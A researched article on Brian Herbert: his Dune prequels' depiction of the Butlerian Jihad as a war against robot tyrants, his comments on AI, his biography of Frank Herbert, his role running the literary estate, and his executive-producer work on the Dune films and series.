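In Popular Science's interpretation of the original Jihad, overreliance on computer programs had created a ruling class of technocrats, and people feared those who designed and controlled the AI more than the AI itself. Readers who share this view can object that the computer tyrant with robot armies in the Legends trilogy is a much more familiar enemy, and that defeating it doesn't require anyone to think about their own dependence on machines or about who owns them.

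Dune Novels' official summary of *The Butlerian Jihad* supports the complaint. It describes a war that will free humans from their "machine masters", whereas the masters in Frank Herbert's sentence are human. The murder of Serena's son also makes the machines the enemy. A robot killing a baby is an obvious reason to fight, and is easier to dramatise than a people slowly losing the habit of thinking for itself. The same image has reached television. GamesRadar+ wrote that the war in the opening of *Dune: Prophecy* looks a lot like the future in the *Terminator* films.

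Brian Herbert doesn't seem to mind that *Terminator* resembles the Butlerian Jihad. In the 2018 Science Fiction Book Club interview, a reader asked him about a fan theory that *Terminator* came from the Jihad. He said he had noticed the likeness himself, and added, "DUNE came before Terminator." The novel *Dune* did come first, in 1965. But the reader had described an army of robot soldiers that enslaves humanity until human rebels defeat it, and the novels that tell that story began to appear in 2002, 18 years after the first *Terminator* film.

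The Titans are the best answer to the complaint, because they show that Herbert and Anderson did not overlook the human masters. Their fall also extends Frank Herbert's idea by showing that people who use machines to rule may lose control of them too. Human collaborators do much of Omnius's work, and it was a human traitor who first suggested the virus. But the Titans' conquest and loss of power both happened long before the first novel starts, and for most of the three long books the enemy is a computer.

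Frank Herbert's own novels also allow for dangerous machines. His glossary mentions conscious robots, and in *God Emperor of Dune* Leto II describes a self-improving hunting machine that might have wiped out all life. A war involving robots therefore does not contradict his work, but the critics are right that making robots the main enemy changes the emphasis considerably.

Brian Herbert's usual defence is that he and Anderson followed his father's plan. He told Critical Blast in 2009 that their major novels follow Frank Herbert's outline for a "23,000 year epic". The publicity for *The Butlerian Jihad* also describes them as working from Frank Herbert's notes. Neither statement shows how much the notes contain about the Jihad, and nobody has published a page of them that describes Omnius, the Titans or the killing of Serena's child.

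His account of the machines' return is more specific and less helpful to his case. In 2009 he said that he and Anderson had his father's plot for the seventh novel and knew where his father was going, and that "we wove that all in", meaning Erasmus, Omnius and the old events. In a 2015 interview, which Weiner (2024) later posted in full in *Reflections on Arrakis*, he listed Erasmus among the new characters that he and Anderson had written about. So the two robots came from the books he wrote with Anderson, not from Frank Herbert. The unpublished outline may still have called for some kind of machine enemy. But *Chapterhouse: Dune* strongly hints that Daniel and Marty are Face Dancers who have broken free of their makers, and a reader with only the published text would have no reason to expect Omnius.

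In 2018 another reader asked whether the conclusion followed Frank Herbert's ideas or had changed with advances in technology. Brian Herbert replied only that the two novels were based on his father's Dune 7 notes, without saying whether newer technology had influenced the ending. Two years later he told Inverse that the new novels fit into his father's canon and "become canon themselves". Being canon may determine which facts a film or game has to respect, but it can't establish what Frank Herbert intended.

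### What Brian Herbert has said himself

Herbert's own remarks about AI are few and brief. The earliest is from an interview he and Anderson gave to January Magazine in January 2000. After Anderson said that the war against the thinking machines was the next big story they wanted to tell, Herbert said, "Isn't that timely, also?" He added that artificial intelligence was something "we're concerned about now", but didn't say who was concerned or what they feared.

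When Weiner asked Brian Herbert in 2015 which current issues the new Dune novels reflected, he named finite resources, lying politicians, religious squabbles and the likelihood that women would make better leaders than men. He did not include AI, although he had by then co-written seven novels whose plots centred on thinking machines or the fight against them. He did name Erasmus, "the robot who wants to be human", as one of his favourite characters to write about.

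His clearest statement came in 2018, when he listed "beware of thinking machines" third among the big messages of his father's series. He added a warning about charismatic leaders to the first message and one about oil and water to the second, but did not elaborate on the third. Later in the same interview he said that *Dune* was ultimately about people and human potential, "not about science or machines".

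He said a little more in a WIRED interview before the 2021 film's release. Asked about Dune's influence on technology, he recalled that his father would not have a television in the house in the 1950s and had then extrapolated: "what if computers were running everything and they enslaved us". That fairly summarizes the books he wrote with Anderson, in which computers enslave people, but it leaves out the human masters of *Dune*.

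Another remark in the WIRED interview comes closer to the original warning, though Herbert wasn't talking about AI. He said that his father called modern life a "light switch society" and liked to ask what would happen if people lost access to their technology. When Frank Herbert taught a class on utopias and dystopias at the University of Washington, he took his students camping and made them live off the land, eating fish, grubs and red ants. The danger in that story is dependence on technology, even if machines never rebel.

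In 2022 Looper's *Writers Brian Herbert And Kevin J. Anderson Discuss The Enduring Legacy* asked how the political themes of Dune applied to the present. Herbert again spoke of leaders, scarce resources and women. He mentioned the Mentats, who are "like human computers", as an example of his father's faith in human potential. He did not discuss a real AI system in any of these interviews or say what anyone should do about one.

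A short search of the web and the news found no statement by Brian Herbert on AI from 2023 to 2026. /Film's *How Dune Author Brian Herbert Feels About The Timothée Chalamet Movies* quotes a 2024 Facebook post of his, but that post is about the films. He may have discussed AI at a convention or in an interview that is hard to find. On the available evidence, he has no known position on chatbots, AI regulation or bans.

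Other people have also drawn on the Jihad for their own arguments. Jones (2024), in a *Fortune* newsletter, used the release of *Dune: Part Two* to raise the threat of artificial intelligence. McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, reported that a 20-year-old man arrested after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord. PauseAI and Stop AI, two campaign groups whose forums he had visited, condemned violence and distanced themselves from the attack. McBryde had expected the Jihad to turn from a literary metaphor into political vocabulary, and was uncomfortable at being right.

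## The biography, the literary estate and the films

Brian Herbert began collecting material for a book about his father nearly 20 years before he met Anderson. He told Publishers Weekly in February 2003 that he started in 1978 with notes on the backs of wine labels. His parents encouraged him to keep a family journal, which he did until Frank died in 1986. He then started writing the book. The manuscript was more than 2,000 rough pages long when his brother, Bruce, read it, some time before Bruce's death in June 1993. Tor published the book in April 2003 as *Dreamer of Dune*, at 576 pages.

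Three years earlier, in January 2000, he had given a different starting date, telling January Magazine that he began the biography in 1991 and that it took him five years. Perhaps he spent the late 1980s on rough drafts from the journal and counted only the later work as the biography. A 2,000-page draft by 1993 is easier to believe if he started in the late 1980s. If he finished in about 1996, it took another seven years for the book to be published. By then he was a bestselling Dune novelist, and Publishers Weekly expected the book to benefit from a miniseries of *Children of Dune* that the Sci-Fi Channel had scheduled for March, the month before publication.

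### Where *Dune* came from

As part of his research for the biography, Brian traced the origins of *Dune* and connected everything his father had written, published or not, with the series. He told January Magazine about two of the sources he found.

In 1958 Frank Herbert went to Florence, Oregon, to write a magazine article about the US Department of Agriculture's work planting grasses to keep sand dunes from moving across the highways. He soon began thinking about messiahs who lead desert peoples, and about what politics and religion would look like if the whole Earth turned to desert. The article, "They Stopped the Moving Sands", finally appeared in *The Road to Dune* in 2005.

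The other source was Burley, a town near Tacoma where Frank's favourite grandparents lived. It had been a socialist colony with its own money, hotel and cigar store. The colony had failed by 1911, but some members were still around when Frank was a boy, and Brian believes their talk gave his father an early education in politics. Frank later worked on four election campaigns, and his candidates lost all of them. The dunes are the better-supported source because the article exists, while Burley's influence is a reasonable inference by Brian.

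Brian told Weiner that in San Francisco in the early 1960s he often heard Frank read passages of *Dune* aloud to Beverly, and the biography describes her comments. According to the Publishers Weekly review, the biography also traces other influences, from T. E. Lawrence and Carl Jung to Zen Buddhism. Brian has sometimes been less open about influences when promoting the series. He told Looper in 2022 that he wouldn't want to "disparage" *Dune* by saying anything had influenced his father, although later in the interview he mentioned *Beowulf* and Lord Raglan's 1936 study of mythical heroes.

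### A father and two sons

Brian describes an often unhappy childhood. Frank's father had been a police officer and taught him interrogation methods. Frank got a Second World War lie detector and regularly used it on both boys, always while Beverly was at work. When Publishers Weekly asked whether his father had meant it seriously, Brian answered, "Never a joke!" According to the magazine's review, Frank never quite accepted that Bruce was gay. Bruce cried when he read the manuscript because it described a friendship with their father that he could never have, although he and Frank made peace before Frank died.

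Brian's best memory is of 1955, when Frank bought a used hearse and drove the family to Mexico, singing and cracking jokes. Brian told Critical Blast in 2009 that people in the village where they settled distrusted them and stripped the car of its hubcaps and mirrors. All the parts reappeared after Frank cured a powerful priest's infected hand. Brian told Publishers Weekly that the hearse was a 1948 model, but told Critical Blast that it was a 1941 model. The discrepancy is trivial, but he made his first notes when he was about 30, so much of what he writes about his childhood must rest on similarly fallible memories.

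Brian and his father, Frank, were estranged until Brian's mid-twenties. He told Critical Blast that his mother's lung cancer changed his mind about Frank. Beverly had given up her own fiction to support the family by writing advertisements for department stores. When she fell ill and was given six months to live, Frank became her cook, maid and nurse and built her a house in Hawaii, where she could breathe more easily. She lived for ten years. Brian said the hardest part of the biography was portraying his own feelings and looking at the situation fairly, and said of his father, "I totally forgave him."

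*Dreamer of Dune* was a finalist in 2004 for the Hugo Award for works about science fiction, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. Unlike his Nebula credit, this was a place on the final ballot. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the book "compulsively readable" and moving, but sometimes "painfully obsessive" and full of extraneous detail.

There is good reason to trust the book on family life, because it includes the lie detector and the treatment of Bruce, which an estate would be unlikely to choose for publicity. It is less reliable on Frank's importance. Brian controls his father's papers, earns money from his reputation and admires him enormously. He told Critical Blast, for example, that Frank had invented containerised shipping in a 1955 novel and that the Japanese had then taken the idea from him, a claim for which a biographer from outside the family would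 have wanted much more evidence than a son's word.

### Who runs the estate

Herbert Properties LLC holds the copyright in the Dune series. Legendary Entertainment (2018), which now makes the Dune films, said in a press release that the family manages Herbert Properties and named Brian Herbert, Byron Merritt and Kim Herbert as officers. Merritt and Kim Herbert are Frank Herbert's grandson and granddaughter, according to Bell of Lost Souls' *Geekery* (2016).

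Publishers' biographies have called Brian both president and co-manager, and both descriptions are right, since president is his title and co-managing is work he shares with others. Spry quotes him in *Villeneuve’s Dune is the “definitive film adaptation,” the author's son says* (October 2020) as saying that he is president of the company managing the estate and so has extensive duties "co-managing" its projects. His Bookreporter biography, on a page that includes *Princess of Dune* (2023), still calls him president, and there is no sign that he has stepped down.

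Herbert has to fit the estate's business around his writing. He told Spry that emails and contracts pile up while he is in the middle of a novel. At the time, he had just finished his half of the first draft of *The Lady of Caladan*, writing a chapter a day for a total of 70,500 words in 35 days, and was setting aside time to catch up on business.

The estate's licences cover novels, comics, games, film and television. According to the 2018 press release, Herbert Properties and Legendary together gave Gale Force Nine, a tabletop games publisher, a "master" licence to make its own games and bring in other companies. The first was Modiphius, which was to publish a role-playing game. The games could draw on Frank's books, the books by Brian and Anderson, and the film that Legendary was then preparing.

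Brian told Looper that in such projects, even games, he tries "to protect the 'Dune' canon", the facts about the fictional world that other works are expected to respect. He told Spry that he and Anderson both do "canon work" for films and television, with Merritt's help. This seems to mean checking scripts and designs for contradictions, and compiling the Dune Concordance prepared him well for it. He gave neither interviewer an example of anything he had stopped or changed.

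By protecting the Dune canon, Herbert also protects his own books. He co-writes new Dune novels, says that they become canon, and heads the company that licenses them alongside his father's. Nobody independent of the estate decides whether the new novels belong in the canon. Readers who dislike them can ignore them, but a company that needs the estate's permission can't do so as easily.

### Comics and graphic novels

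Herbert and Anderson write the scripts for the Dune comics themselves. BOOM! Studios began publishing a 12-issue adaptation of *House Atreides* in October 2020 and followed it with *House Harkonnen*. Anderson said the first series had taken well over a decade to arrange. Herbert told Spry that the comics were a good way to reach new readers because the story comes before *Dune*.

A separate series from Abrams adapts *Dune* itself in three volumes. Brian gave Anderson a detailed outline of the whole novel, and Anderson, who had more experience with comics, chose what to use from the outline and the book. They kept Frank's order of chapters and scenes. Anderson told Looper that they learned from this why *Dune* is so hard to film, since readers need a lot of information before the story can get going. Long conversations were also difficult, so the artists showed the desert or people walking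 through caves while the characters talk. Abrams let the number of pages vary, whereas a monthly comic has exactly 22.

Abrams also publishes *Dune Messiah: Book 1*, drawn by Michael Shelfer with a cover painted by Bill Sienkiewicz. *The ‘Dune Messiah’ Graphic Novel Wastes No Time* (Colbert, 2026), published on October 7, shows preview pages, including a scene with Bronso of Ix, who is in prison for saying that Paul Atreides lost his humanity in his rise to power. The November release helps both the book and the next film, which opens six weeks later and continues Paul's story as emperor.

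### Lynch, the miniseries and Paramount

Brian has long had mixed feelings about David Lynch's 1984 film of *Dune*. In 2003 he called it "dark and mysterious" but hard to understand, and objected to the rain that falls on the desert planet at the end. In 2009 he told Critical Blast that it was "still a very good film", and in 2015 he praised its cast and its look. His emphasis has changed more than his opinion, which is roughly that Lynch captured the right feeling but made mistakes with parts of the plot.

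Brian also told Neuman in 2009 that the film failed in the United States because Universal Pictures changed presidents just as Lynch finished. He said the new president disliked the film and cancelled reviewers he expected to be unfriendly. That may have hurt the film, but Brian himself had found it confusing, which is a simpler reason for audiences to stay away.

Brian preferred the two television miniseries, *Frank Herbert's Dune* (2000) and *Frank Herbert's Children of Dune* (2003), as guides to the story. Richard Rubinstein produced both, and together they cover the first three novels. Brian said the Sci-Fi Channel's version followed the plot "perfectly".

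Meanwhile, he and Anderson were pitching *House Atreides* to film studios. Paramount decided on a new version of *Dune* instead, with Peter Berg as director. By August 2009 the pair were technical advisers. They met Berg and the scriptwriter, gave them detailed advice about the fictional world and stressed authenticity. Brian told Critical Blast that he was sure the screenplay would be good. Paramount never made the film, and Flickering Myth lists Berg and another director, Pierre Morel, among those who tried and failed to film *Dune*.

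### The deal with Legendary

In 2015 Brian told Weiner that it would be best to adapt *Dune* and some of the other novels as cinema films and the rest as television miniseries. On November 21, 2016, Legendary Entertainment (2016) announced that it had acquired the film and television rights to *Dune* in a deal with the estate. Anderson (2016), in *New Dune Film/TV Announcement from Legendary*, wrote that the deal had been "fifteen years in the making".

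The announcement, reproduced in full in /Film's *Legendary Entertainment Acquires Rights To Make 'Dune' Movie And TV Series* (2016), already named Brian, Merritt and Kim Herbert as executive producers. Legendary had not yet appointed a director or commissioned a script. Denis Villeneuve, who later directed the films, had said only that he was interested.

An executive producer credit can go to someone who runs the budget, to an investor, or to the person who owns the book. A rights holder usually gets the credit as a term of the sale, often with a fee and sometimes with a right to be consulted. It doesn't normally bring control of the script or the final cut. The Herberts' credits appear to be of this kind, since Legendary announced them together with its purchase of the rights. The contract is not public, so it is not known whether the estate can veto anything.

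Brian is credited as an executive producer on all three of Villeneuve's films. Rotten Tomatoes lists him in that role for *Dune* (2021), as does the studio text that Limelight Cinemas reproduces. For *Dune: Part Two* (2024), Warner Bros. Discovery's *Warner Bros. Pictures and Legendary Pictures Return to Arrakis* lists him in the same role and Anderson as creative consultant. John Harrison, who wrote and directed the 2000 miniseries, and Rubinstein are also executive producers of *Part Two*, perhaps because of their earlier stake in the property.

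*Dune: Part Three* opens in North America on December 18, 2026, and elsewhere from December 16. The press release in Awards Radar's *Official Trailer Released for 'Dune: Part Three'* (2026) again lists Brian, Merritt and Kim Herbert as executive producers and adds Anderson. The studio names five other people, including Villeneuve, as the film's producers, though some accounts give Brian that title.

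### What he did on the films

The first film is the best documented, mostly in *The Art and Soul of Dune* by Tanya Lapointe, an executive producer on the film. /Film's *Frank Herbert's Son Provided Input On Denis Villeneuve's Dune Script* summarises her account. Brian heard early of Villeneuve's interest but decided not to contact him while no studio was involved. After the Legendary deal, the screenwriter Eric Roth sent Brian long emails and then met him. Roth assured Brian that he and Villeneuve meant to stay close to Frank's story. Brian and his associates then commented on the script, and Villeneuve adopted some of their recommendations.

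He also advised the producers Mary Parent and Cale Boyter to remember "discriminating" Dune fans while they looked for a director, according to /Film. In 2019 he and his wife watched the filming of several scenes in Budapest. This was real consultation, but neither article identifies a line or scene that he changed. Lapointe's book is also an official account of a production whose producers wanted the estate's goodwill, so it was unlikely to cover disagreements at length.

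Much less is recorded about Brian's involvement in the two later films. He attended a private screening of *Part Two* and wrote on Facebook that it and the first film together were "by far the best film interpretation" of *Dune*. Villeneuve wrote the screenplay for *Part Three* with Brian K. Vaughan, and no account describes what Brian Herbert contributed to it. /Film's article predicts that Herbert will no doubt keep the film faithful to his father's vision, but this assumption is based on little more than his credit.

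Brian Herbert's praise for the film adaptations is weak evidence of their quality. He called Villeneuve's first film "THE definitive film adaptation" a year before it opened, when he had seen only a trailer and some of the shooting, and he had been nearly as confident about Peter Berg's planned version. His complaints about Lynch's film are more informative because making them didn't help him sell anything.

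*Dune: Prophecy*, which premiered on HBO in November 2024, is more closely connected to his own writing. Legendary and HBO developed it as *Dune: The Sisterhood* after the adaptation rights to *Sisterhood of Dune* were optioned. HBO says only that the series was inspired by the novel, which he and Anderson published in 2012 and which follows the aftermath of the machine war. HBO's press page lists Brian as an executive producer, Merritt and Kim Herbert as executive producers for the estate, and Anderson as a co-producer. Production of a second season began in November 2025.

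When Looper asked in 2022 how involved he and Anderson were in the series, Brian mentioned only the option and the public announcements. Alison Schapker, who runs the series, connected it with ChatGPT in an interview that GamesRadar+ quotes, saying that people were "totally giving over their thinking".

The film Brian had wanted to see for longest was an adaptation of *House Atreides*. He was pitching it to studios before 2009, and in 2020 he told Spry that the comic's artwork had convinced him "more than ever" that the novel would make an excellent film. By then he was president of the company that held the rights and an executive producer of the new *Dune*, but the film still hasn't been made.
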